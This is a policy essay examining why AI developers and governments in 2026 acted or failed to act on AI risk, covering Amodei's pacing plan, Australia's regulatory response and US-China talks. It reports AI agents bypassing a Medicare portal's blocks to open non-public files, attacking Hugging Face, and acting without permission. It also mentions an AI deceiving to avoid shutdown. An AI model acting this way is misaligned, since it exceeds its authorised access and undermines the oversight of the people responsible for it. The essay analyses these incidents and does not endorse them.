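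Yet there is a good reason to ask for coordination first. Like the household that does better by keeping its money whatever its neighbours do, each developer does better by carrying on whatever its rivals do. A household that pays alone still removes some of the infection, but if a careful developer pauses and a careless one takes the lead, the danger may not fall at all and could even rise.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. First, AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". They did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause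 hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei also says he did not support a slowdown in 2023 because models were then too weak to show the faults that worried researchers, so developers would have had little use for the extra time. Current models do show those faults, and he thinks an extra year or two of research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This is a change in efficacy belief, which he reports alongside a new sense of threat. His essay therefore fits de Swaan's account closely, but it cannot show whether either belief would have been enough without the other.

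His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to that of its own employees, so that they can check how it trains its models as well as what it releases.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. That step slows development much less than the others, but they depend on it, because a developer that agrees to slow down has to know whether its rivals are cheating. De Swaan similarly thought that trust and compulsion made each other easier. Companies can't readily arrange the compulsion themselves, and Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between them would be legally difficult without government support. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3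 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wanted companies to agree on voluntary standards in the meantime.

Altman promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Musk, the head of a third developer, endorsed the essay. He doubted that research itself would slow but thought companies could still withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would do little about the summer's accidents, which happened during tests, before or apart from any public release.

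Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed. ETV Bharat reported in September that he had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and had pointed to Meta's decision to delay a Muse model over safety and security concerns. If one company can hold back an unsafe product without waiting for its rivals, the free-rider problem is less of an excuse than the other executives suggest. But delaying one model is easier than slowing all research. Meta was also behind OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave it a commercial reason to oppose a slowdown that might stop it catching up.

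The 14-day rule gives a rough measure of the free-rider problem. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, but Anthropic waits only 14, as UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) points out. Acting alone, the company accepts about a sixth to a quarter of the delay its chief executive wants for everyone. It loses less than 14 days of progress because its researchers can keep using the previous model. UNN attributes the gap to investors who want new models quickly. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says the wait may become longer.

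In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would do nothing on its own beyond accepting evaluators. He also reports the company's view that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI. The November measures went further than he had expected but stayed close to what that view allows. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks even the proposed law would be inadequate. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower work, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants an early pause followed by negotiations with China. If he is right, the most important free-rider problem is between countries, and no agreement among American companies can solve it.

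### Whether the warnings are advertising

Some critics think the warnings serve the companies that issue them. They argue that talk of extinction is advertising, because a product dangerous enough to threaten humanity must also be worth buying, or that leading developers want strict rules because their smaller competitors could not afford to follow them. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto found that views of Amodei's September essay ranged from calling it a marketing ploy before the share sale to calling its proposal nowhere near strong enough.

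*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive called for a slower one, and that it was preparing to sell shares. A limit that slows every developer equally preserves their order in the race. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, compares the situation to letting makers of new medicines design the approval process for cheap copies. It objects in particular to Anthropic's wish to restrict open-source models, which compete with the models Anthropic sells.

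We can test the second version against the rules Amodei asks for. A company that mainly wanted protection from competitors and regulators would presumably prefer a single federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields compliant companies from lawsuits. Amodei opposes both provisions. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that compliance should not protect a company from liability. This is evidence against the charge, but it isn't decisive, because strict rules would still burden small developers more, and Amodei gives up nothing by proposing a law that Congress has not passed.

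Actions that cost money are better evidence. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches that quotes him, is sceptical of the November delay as well, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run or will see the run start. The products that bring in money appeared on schedule. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before its shares began trading.

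The same writer accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. It presented the delay as a danger to investors because safety measures could slow its progress and reduce its revenue. This would be an odd way to describe the delay if it were meant as advertising. However, Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent on the morning the delay became news, which suggests that investors did not see six weeks as a serious loss. The rise is hard to interpret, though, because index funds had to buy the shares that day.

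Anthropic could also afford the delay. Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand before the share sale, which raised about $81 billion more. Even a costly pause did not threaten its survival, and it might have behaved differently if it had been short of cash.

OpenAI's shelved release is the hardest case to explain with the advertising theory. OpenAI admitted that the model did things without permission, which gives businesses a reason not to buy it. A company that wanted to advertise would call its model too powerful to sell. Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, and he thinks it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. If the advertising theory were right, Anthropic would have stressed the danger when it was selling shares.

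Publicity and concern for market share probably influenced how and when the companies spoke, but they don't explain everything the companies did. Amodei can sincerely believe a warning that is good for his business, just as Hamburg's doctors sincerely held medical theories that suited the city's merchants.

### Moral concern and the staff who left

Moral concern could explain some of these decisions, even if nothing threatened the decision-makers. Amodei has worked on the risks of AI since 2016, before he had a company to protect. He describes his motives in terms of medicine and human welfare. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, which gives him a reason to hurry as well as to be careful. But he heads a company and wants readers to trust him, so his statements are weak evidence on their own.

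Jacob Coxon's resignation is stronger evidence. Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left in September and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his shares in the company had vested. Alberto credits his departure with bringing safety concerns to a much wider public, shortly before Amodei's essay appeared.

A sense of duty explains Coxon's resignation better than self-interest does. He would die in such a catastrophe too, but resigning hardly changed his own chance of survival, and it cost him money. Because of the free-rider problem, a purely selfish employee would be expected to keep the shares and hope that somebody else speaks out. His resignation does not refute the claim, however, because he did not run Anthropic and could not commit it to anything.

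Employees can nevertheless turn their moral concern into a threat to the firm. AI companies compete for a small number of researchers, and Anthropic's prospectus lists the loss of important staff as a risk. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its researchers had raised. In each case, even a manager with no moral concern would have had a reason to listen.

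UA.News reported that Anthropic has used its delay to move dozens of engineers from work on new capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were to follow. The researchers who remain have influence over the company's pace as long as it needs them to build its models, but Amodei says AI is doing a growing share of that work.

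## Governments after AI agents entered real systems

The AI agents that broke into companies in 2026 also reached government websites. OpenAI's agents entered a health data portal in Australia and probed government sites in the United States, and the public in both countries learned of this in September. Both governments could read the same reports about that summer's attack on Hugging Face. If governments act on AI risk only when they feel threatened, the government whose leaders felt more exposed should have committed to more action.

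### The Medicare portal

Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, has a website that gives researchers aggregated statistics. On 18 June the site blocked a request from an OpenAI agent that was researching public spending on medicine. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent got around the blocks, opened both public and non-public files, and obtained health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI said that it had not intended this and had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

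OpenAI discovered the breach in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. The notice went to a low-level public email inbox, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. About a week before the notice, Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "unacceptable", but Marles said its impact was "relatively minor". The portal was old and separate from the systems that hold patients' details. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports at least four breached government sites, but Marles said the agents' contact with the other three had been normal.

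### What Australia did next

Australia had earlier chosen light regulation. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* describes a national AI plan that dropped proposals for mandatory guardrails and relied on existing laws. The plan gave A$30 million to a new AI Safety Institute, which could advise but had no legal powers.

The portal breach cannot explain the Australian government's decision to legislate, because the government began to change course before it heard about the breach. In July it created an Office of AI to oversee the design of national standards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. It was also preparing AI laws that would take effect in 2027, and TimesLIVE reports that ministers had already begun to speak more forcefully about regulation.

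It had more influence on what the government proposed. In late September Albanese set up a taskforce to review how officials handle AI incidents, and announced a forensic investigation with help from the country's signals intelligence agency. Australia also joined more than 20 other countries in backing a call by the leaders of Finland and Norway for control of frontier models. In October, when reporting was still voluntary, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

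On 10 November Albanese said the government had accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and would create an AI safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* lists six duties that the government is considering for AI companies:

1. Keep safety controls in place throughout a model's development and use.
2. Identify and manage serious risks.
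3. Notify the government promptly about incidents.
4. Allow independent assessments of their models.
5. Publish their safety frameworks.
6. Respond when standards and rules change.

Officials will also consider a new crime of failing to prevent harm. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a company could commit it if its model engaged in harmful conduct that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop. Prosecutors would not have to find anyone who intended the model to break in. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current Australian law, and that police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

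The reporting duty and the proposed crime closely match the failures at Medicare, where OpenAI gave notice late and nobody was answerable for the agent. But neither is law yet. The recommendations are only that officials consider reporting requirements, and they set no rule or start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The timetable may also have slipped. In September an assistant minister promised a bill by the end of the year, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* (in Russian). By November the government planned to introduce it in 2027. The head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people who could test the models would come from.

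It is unclear whether Australian ministers acted because they felt threatened. Albanese said that the direct effects were minor but that a similar incident elsewhere might have more serious ones. That is a fear about the future, which the breach made easier to believe. Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher quoted by TimesLIVE, thought ministers had decided that local politics favoured action even if Washington objected. If so, they were responding to voters, which also fits the tougher language used before the breach became known.

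As with Europe's AI Act, most of the cost of Australia's rules would fall on American companies. The rules were still risky for the government, which wanted investment from OpenAI and Anthropic and had already angered the Trump administration with its social media laws. Both companies had partnerships in data centres that would be among the country's largest. But they supported a reporting duty, which made that part of the plan less risky.

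### Voluntary measures in Washington

The US government had at least as much reason for concern. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites during the summer. US officials had also spent the spring preparing banks for AI-enabled hacking.

President Trump nevertheless rejected new limits. In mid-September, Axios reported his view that AI needed only one guardrail, a strong and smart president. On 29 September he signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton* describes it as self-policing.

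On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" where the law allowed and told officials to propose a federal definition, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. On 4 October he created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are the heads of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the government's personnel office, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

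The Force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what role the government should play. It will also review how agencies learn of breaches, hacks and other failures. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the Force's recommendations on responding to incidents are to rely on existing government powers. Australia finished a comparable review in about seven weeks.

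| | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI's agents did | Entered a Medicare data portal | Probed government sites |
| Review of incident reporting | Finished in November 2026 | Due around February 2027 |
| Outside checks on developers | Planned as a legal duty | Promised in a voluntary accord |
| Penalties | Planned, with a new regulator | None in the accord |
| Home of leading frontier developers | No | Yes |

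Two American investigations could have more effect than the accord. Reuters reported on 30 September that the FTC was examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so the disclosure did not cause it. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson now also helps lead the Force, whose job includes coordinating the government's engagement with the same companies.

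Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened the other inquiry, which is into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Cybernews reports that several legislators from both parties had responded to recent warnings with alarm and called for action. A Senate inquiry can expose what a company did and help build support for a law, but until it leads to one, it shows only that senators are paying attention to AI risk, not that they have made it a priority.

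### Disbelief or the race with China

One explanation for this restraint is that Trump didn't believe the warnings. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* says he had consistently dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), from a conservative outlet that shares this scepticism, says the administration largely resisted "AI doomerism". But someone can doubt that AI will cause extinction and still take hacking seriously, and the June order on cyber defence and the Force's instructions both treat AI-enabled intrusions as real.

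Clayton's argument suggests a different explanation. Townhall quotes him as saying, "The risk of not being first is high." He thought that coming second would increase the dangers, particularly from America's adversaries, and that leading would help the country deal with them.

An official who reasons this way can hold all three of de Swaan's beliefs but see faster development as the remedy. To that official, a rule that slows American companies would seem to reduce protection.

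Trump made a similar argument in November. "I don't mind guardrails," he told CBS News, but he did not want to put America in a "deep second position". Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) also reports that he claimed China had no guardrails except what President Xi Jinping decided. According to the article, Beijing has complex rules on how people use AI, and some Chinese companies deliberately limit their models' hacking abilities. Trump may have been misinformed, or he may have found the comparison useful.

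The American measures required little, which is consistent with both explanations. A president who disbelieved the warnings might sign a voluntary accord to quiet critics, and so might one who believed them but cared more about China. Trump's interest in a deal with Beijing would be better evidence, because a president who thinks the danger is imaginary has little reason to want one, while one who fears falling behind should be readier to accept limits that also bind his rival. But all the evidence from before November comes from public statements, so it reveals little about what Trump privately feared.

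### The outages of November

In mid-November, technology failures disrupted American life for about a week. A global outage affected hundreds of millions of Microsoft users, and a halt to air travel disrupted more than 18,000 flights, according to The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages* (2026). The failures also affected major banks and the National Security Agency's internal network, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Replaces Cyber Chief as Stephen Miller Reportedly Pushes Him Out*.

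Cybersecurity experts told Reuters that the failures were probably linked to companies' rush to patch newly discovered flaws. AI tools had made these flaws much easier to find. If the experts are right, part of the damage came from the quick patching that officials had recommended to banks in the spring. But companies that delay a patch to avoid breaking their own systems give attackers more time to exploit the flaw. HeadTopics reports that Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said the time between the detection of a flaw and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours.

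The outages were a better test of self-interest than the probing of websites, because they reached the state's own systems and embarrassed its leaders. The president's party had also just lost both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections. Trump's message to worried Americans was "Tell them to relax." Clayton said the disruptions were separate failures connected with maintenance and technical changes, not a coordinated attack.

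On 19 November the White House replaced Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who had helped lead the response to Mythos. Officials said he lacked the right credentials, but other sources called the departure amicable. Cairncross had sometimes clashed with colleagues and technology companies over how to increase oversight of leading models without burdensome rules, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. The day his departure became public, senators questioned Trump's nominee to lead the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency about proposed cuts to the agency's budget and staff.

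If the threat to the administration's reputation prompted the dismissal, it led to a change of personnel, which costs almost nothing, but not immediately to more money for cyber defence. There are two other possible explanations for the lack of new money. Officials who thought the outages were maintenance failures had no reason to treat them as a lesson about AI, and a week is too short to pass a new budget or law.

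### The dialogue with China

On 20 November, a day after replacing the cyber director, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. He explained that super intelligence "may be too super". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a significant change for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China.

The talks behind this announcement had begun before the public knew of any break-ins by AI agents. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, as The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* describes. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said then that they particularly wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. A criminal with such a model could attack either country, so both governments could fear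 this danger without fearing each other. Anthropic had announced Mythos in April.

The leaders returned to the subject when Xi visited Washington in September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the texts that the two governments published afterwards:

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
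| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning system | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two texts are almost the same apart from Trump's preferred term. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Neither text commits either government to limiting what its companies build. Trump had said before the summit that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", and four days after the announcement he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI.

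A trusted communication channel could still prevent a disaster by letting the American and Chinese governments reassure each other after an accident. If an American company's agent entered a Chinese power grid by accident, Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether the United States was attacking them, and a mistake could start a conflict. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would reassure the other in such a case.

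Such a channel benefits both sides without requiring either to give up its position in the race. It therefore avoids the free-rider problem that makes a joint slowdown difficult, which is that a country may gain a lead by secretly breaking its promise. A country that ignores a warning gains little and may start a war by mistake. The dialogue shows that rivals can respond to a shared danger, but it is weak evidence that they would make sacrifices to reduce it.

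Bessent wanted the channel to let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Two days before the leaders met again, the governments still had not published other details the channel needs, including who would staff it and what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

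The meeting took place in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not take major military actions autonomously. China's state news agency reported that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The military understanding extends Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

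TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the new understanding would work or how anyone would check compliance. The two governments would also have to decide which military actions count as major. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. Trump gave no details of the joint guardrails when he returned to Washington.

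The United States continued to compete with China, and just before the summit it tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced technology, including chips in data centres abroad. In Shenzhen, Trump also opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His support for guardrails shared with China is consistent with that position if he mainly feared rules that would bind America but not its chief rival.

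Trump's change therefore fits the rivalry explanation somewhat better than the disbelief explanation. It also came soon after the outages and the lost elections, so a threat to his party's hold on power may have contributed. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, suggests that Trump's confidence that America was ahead gave him more freedom to approve the talks. If he is right, a leader becomes more willing to discuss safety when the threat of losing the race recedes.

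China's motives are harder to judge. Most known incidents had happened at American laboratories, and some people in the industry thought Chinese models were too weak to cause much alarm. But researchers had reported that a group of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent was seeking information from a map service. Tencent said the agents came from tests of other companies' models and had no deliberate target. Chan thinks Chinese laboratories are afraid to disclose anything that could damage their reputations. If so, Chinese officials may know of dangers that the public doesn't, or the laboratories may be hiding those dangers from officials too.

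### State laws from before the break-ins

Some American states passed laws on frontier AI before intrusions by AI agents gave them a reason to. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. The law requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois enacted a law on AI audits on 6 July 2026, five days before OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face. An agent had already entered the Medicare portal, but OpenAI did not yet know.

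The dates rule out those incidents as causes. New York also acted before Mythos, so alarm among banks and federal officials cannot explain its law. Illinois signed its law three months after Mythos, so fear of hacking could have played some part.

The bill's sponsors better explain why New York passed its law. Alex Bores, who introduced it in the state Assembly, had studied computer science and worked in the technology industry. Andrew Gounardes led the effort in the state Senate. They resemble the European legislators who wanted rules for general-purpose models before most of their colleagues had considered them. Voters probably mattered less, because few of them rank AI among their main concerns, so a legislator who ignored it would have had little to fear at the next election.

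It also helped that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the version Hochul signed, while asking for a federal law. She had negotiated changes that brought it closer to a California law that large developers already had to follow. Company support makes a law politically easier to enact, but it may also be a sign that the law requires little that the companies weren't already doing.

State legislators also aren't responsible for managing the rivalry with China, which Clayton could cite to argue that any delay might weaken the country. Most leading frontier developers are based outside New York and Illinois, so their laws mainly bind companies from elsewhere, as Australia's would. California complicates this explanation because it is home to most of these developers and has passed AI laws anyway.

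The New York law is close to a counterexample to the claim that governments act only when they feel threatened, because sponsoring it put Bores at political risk. When he ran for Congress, a political group funded by technology investors and executives named him as its first target and promised to spend heavily against him. He may have expected the fight to win him some support too. Most of the legislators who voted for the law took no comparable risk, and the companies will pay for complying with it.

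## What officials say they fear and which warnings persuade

Most of the evidence about what Trump, Albanese and other leaders feared comes from public statements, and they had reasons to sound calmer or more alarmed than they were. Respondents to an anonymous survey have fewer of those reasons, and the survey also measures fear separately from action.

### American security officials

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 specialists for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. About 87 percent were serving or had served in the US government, and the median respondent had ten years of government experience. They came from the Pentagon, the State Department, the intelligence agencies, the White House, Congress and elsewhere. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers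 Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, reports that they included former under secretaries and retired generals. The respondents answered between 30 April and 15 July 2026, after Anthropic had announced Mythos but before the public knew about the attack on Hugging Face.

The table combines results from the survey report and from *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release about the report.

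| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Ranked misuse of AI by adversaries among the top three threats | 72% |
| Ranked automated disinformation among the top three | 51% |
| Ranked people gradually ceding control to AI among the top three | 39% |
| Median estimate of the chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | 33% |
| Saw at least a 5% chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing 10 million people by 2050 | 40% |
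| Put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept | 61% of those who answered both questions |

Respondents disagreed widely about how likely loss of control is, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 15 to 75 percent. The median estimate was 33 percent, which the press release misreports as the share of respondents who expect it to happen.

The 61 percent in the last row are respondents who thought the risk of a catastrophe was higher than the risk they would accept to keep America ahead in AI. This doesn't show how frightened they were, because the group would include someone who put the risk at 20 percent and would accept 10, as well as someone who put it at 1 percent and would accept none.

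Philip Reiner, who runs IST, and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, write in the foreword that respondents wanted to balance speed and safety while leaning towards caution. These specialists would not prioritise general-purpose, highly autonomous systems. The Pentagon took the opposite view in its January 2026 AI strategy, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

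The survey suggests that many American officials privately want more caution than their government practises, but its respondents may not be typical. About 93 percent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and people who agree to answer more than 70 questions about AI probably think about it more than their colleagues do. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, supported the survey. Some respondents had left government, so they could favour caution without having to defend it to a president.

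The danger the officials ranked first was a threat to the country from adversaries. More than half also expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China. An official with these fears could support either limits on dangerous models or faster development, so the ranking does not predict which policy they would choose.

They had less confidence in the government's ability to respond. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked whether operators could notice an AI agent exceeding its limits, intervene and restore safe behaviour, 48 percent said it depended entirely on implementation, and 26 percent thought it difficult or impossible. The most common complaints about America's defences against AI threats were slow response and weak legal frameworks. Yet 93 percent of the 42 people who completed the cybersecurity section favoured mandatory rules. Many respondents seem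 to believe in a remedy but doubt that their institutions could deliver it, which puts them somewhere between de Swaan's confident and resigned elites.

Respondents doubted that officials could judge the danger well. One described policymakers as "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality". Another complained that the government depended on industry voices and could not do its own evaluations. Cybersecurity Dive reports that respondents worried about regulatory capture, in which companies come to control the rules meant to restrain them. Bessent and Powell also seem to have relied heavily on industry in April, in their case on Anthropic's account of Mythos. Officials who cannot check a warning may reasonably discount it even when it is true.

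### What governments write about AI

Researchers have also studied official documents, which are easier to collect than private opinions but reveal less about what officials believe. For *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, Osaremen Iluobe and Kisso Selvan read 35 speeches, press releases and statements that ten African governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. They also read the AI strategies of the African Union and thirteen countries, and judged by hand how much weight each document gave to development and safety.

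Governments focused mainly on development. Every national strategy scored high on it, as did the public statements of every government except Morocco's. Morocco's statements scored highest on safety, those of Ethiopia, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and Uganda scored low, and the rest fell in between. When governments discussed safety, they nearly always meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity or jobs. They gave little attention to the concentration of power or to the risks of increasingly capable AI systems.

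Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." He feared that his country would fall behind.

The risks officials raise in speeches partly fit the claim that they attend to dangers that can affect them personally. A deepfake can make a politician lose an election. Altered audio clips circulated during Kenya's 2022 campaign, and OpenAI reported attempts to use its technology to influence Ghana's presidential election. Iluobe and Selvan point out that such harms often affect politicians directly. They add that near-term harms also get attention because they have identifiable victims and fit existing kinds of regulation. Governments may therefore concentrate on these harms because they feel exposed or because they know how to respond, and speeches are not enough to tell which.

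The choice of document also affects the result. Ethiopia's statements scored low on safety, but its national strategy scored medium to high. Officials may have cared more about safety than their leaders' speeches suggest, or they may have included the safety passages because such documents usually have them. Iluobe and Selvan warn that strategies often contain ambitions that a government cannot carry out.

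American states showed a similar preference for AI's benefits. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) analysed the 18 reports that state AI committees had published. Fifteen committees gave responsible governance as a motive, eleven gave economic growth, and ten gave better government services.

The researchers scored how fully 18 reports covered AI's benefits and risks in nine areas, such as health and education. In each area, a report received separate scores for benefits and risks, with 0 if it left them out, 1 if it mentioned them briefly and 2 if it discussed them in depth. The 18 reports could therefore earn up to 36 points for benefits and 36 for risks in each area. Government services received 30 points for benefits and 21 for risks, and health received 23 and 17. No report mentioned risks in agriculture.

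None of the 18 committee reports discussed AI systems pursuing their own goals against people's wishes, compared with 48 percent of the 65 documents in a catalogue of research on AI risk. Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because the catalogued documents set out to classify risks. Most of the committee reports also date from 2023 to 2025, before Mythos and the break-ins by AI agents.

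These reports were a poor guide to what states later did. California and Illinois, both among the 18, have since passed laws on frontier AI. So a legislature can act on dangers that its state's AI committee neglected, perhaps because one committed sponsor is enough to introduce a bill.

The three studies differ in how well they measure the beliefs in de Swaan's account:

| Study | Threat | Efficacy belief | Responsibility |
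|---|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Yes, mostly to the country | Partly, through confidence in institutions and controls | Not in the main findings |
| *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* | Only risks that governments mention publicly | No | No |
| Migineishvili and colleagues | Only risks that committees mention publicly | Only through the remedies they recommend | No |

The largest gap in the evidence is whether officials feel responsible for acting on AI risk. Reis measured this sense of responsibility among Brazil's elite by asking whether they would pay more tax for better schools. Researchers could ask AI officials whether their own agency should inspect frontier developers and which part of its budget they would cut to pay for the inspections.

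### Whether leaders have heard the warning

Leaders may also do little about AI risk because nobody has explained it to them. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French AI safety think tank CeSIA, argues this in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a July 2026 LessWrong post. He estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk, and he thinks this is the main reason they aren't worried.

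The estimate rests mostly on two years of his own meetings in European and international institutions. He judges that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums did not know that serious people see a big problem. This is useful first-hand testimony, but the policymakers he met are not a random sample. He also discloses that his organisation does the advocacy he wants others to fund.

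Other figures in the post are easier to check but measure different things. Segerie cites a count of 40 members of the US Congress, about 7 percent, who had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most mental tasks. The count leaves out members who had heard of these subjects but not discussed them publicly. Of 97 meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society. This is evidence of unequal access, although companies could also have raised catastrophic risk.

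He also searched 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance. The word "cyber" appeared in 518, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. A reader objected that people can describe a danger without using those words, and used Anthropic's Claude to check every submission. The reader found that 108, or 7 percent, raised loss of control or a similar concern. One came from the African Union, which warned that AI "could be the 'bad actor'" and might use deception to avoid being shut down. Iluobe and Selvan had found that such long-term risks were peripheral in the Union's AI strategy.

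Segerie replied that he had meant risks to humanity's existence, and that only about nine of the submissions he rechecked described the danger that way. The two counts are compatible because they measure different things. But most of the submissions he discusses came from outside organisations, so neither count is much evidence of what ministers know.

A stronger objection is that leaders have heard the warning and dismissed it. After the AI summit in Delhi, the policy analyst Dean Ball argued that global policy circles treat talk of very powerful AI as impolite and associate it with American imperialism. Segerie answers that the field needs advocates who are independent of American laboratories. If Ball is right, though, advocates who talk to leaders would have to overcome distrust as well as ignorance.

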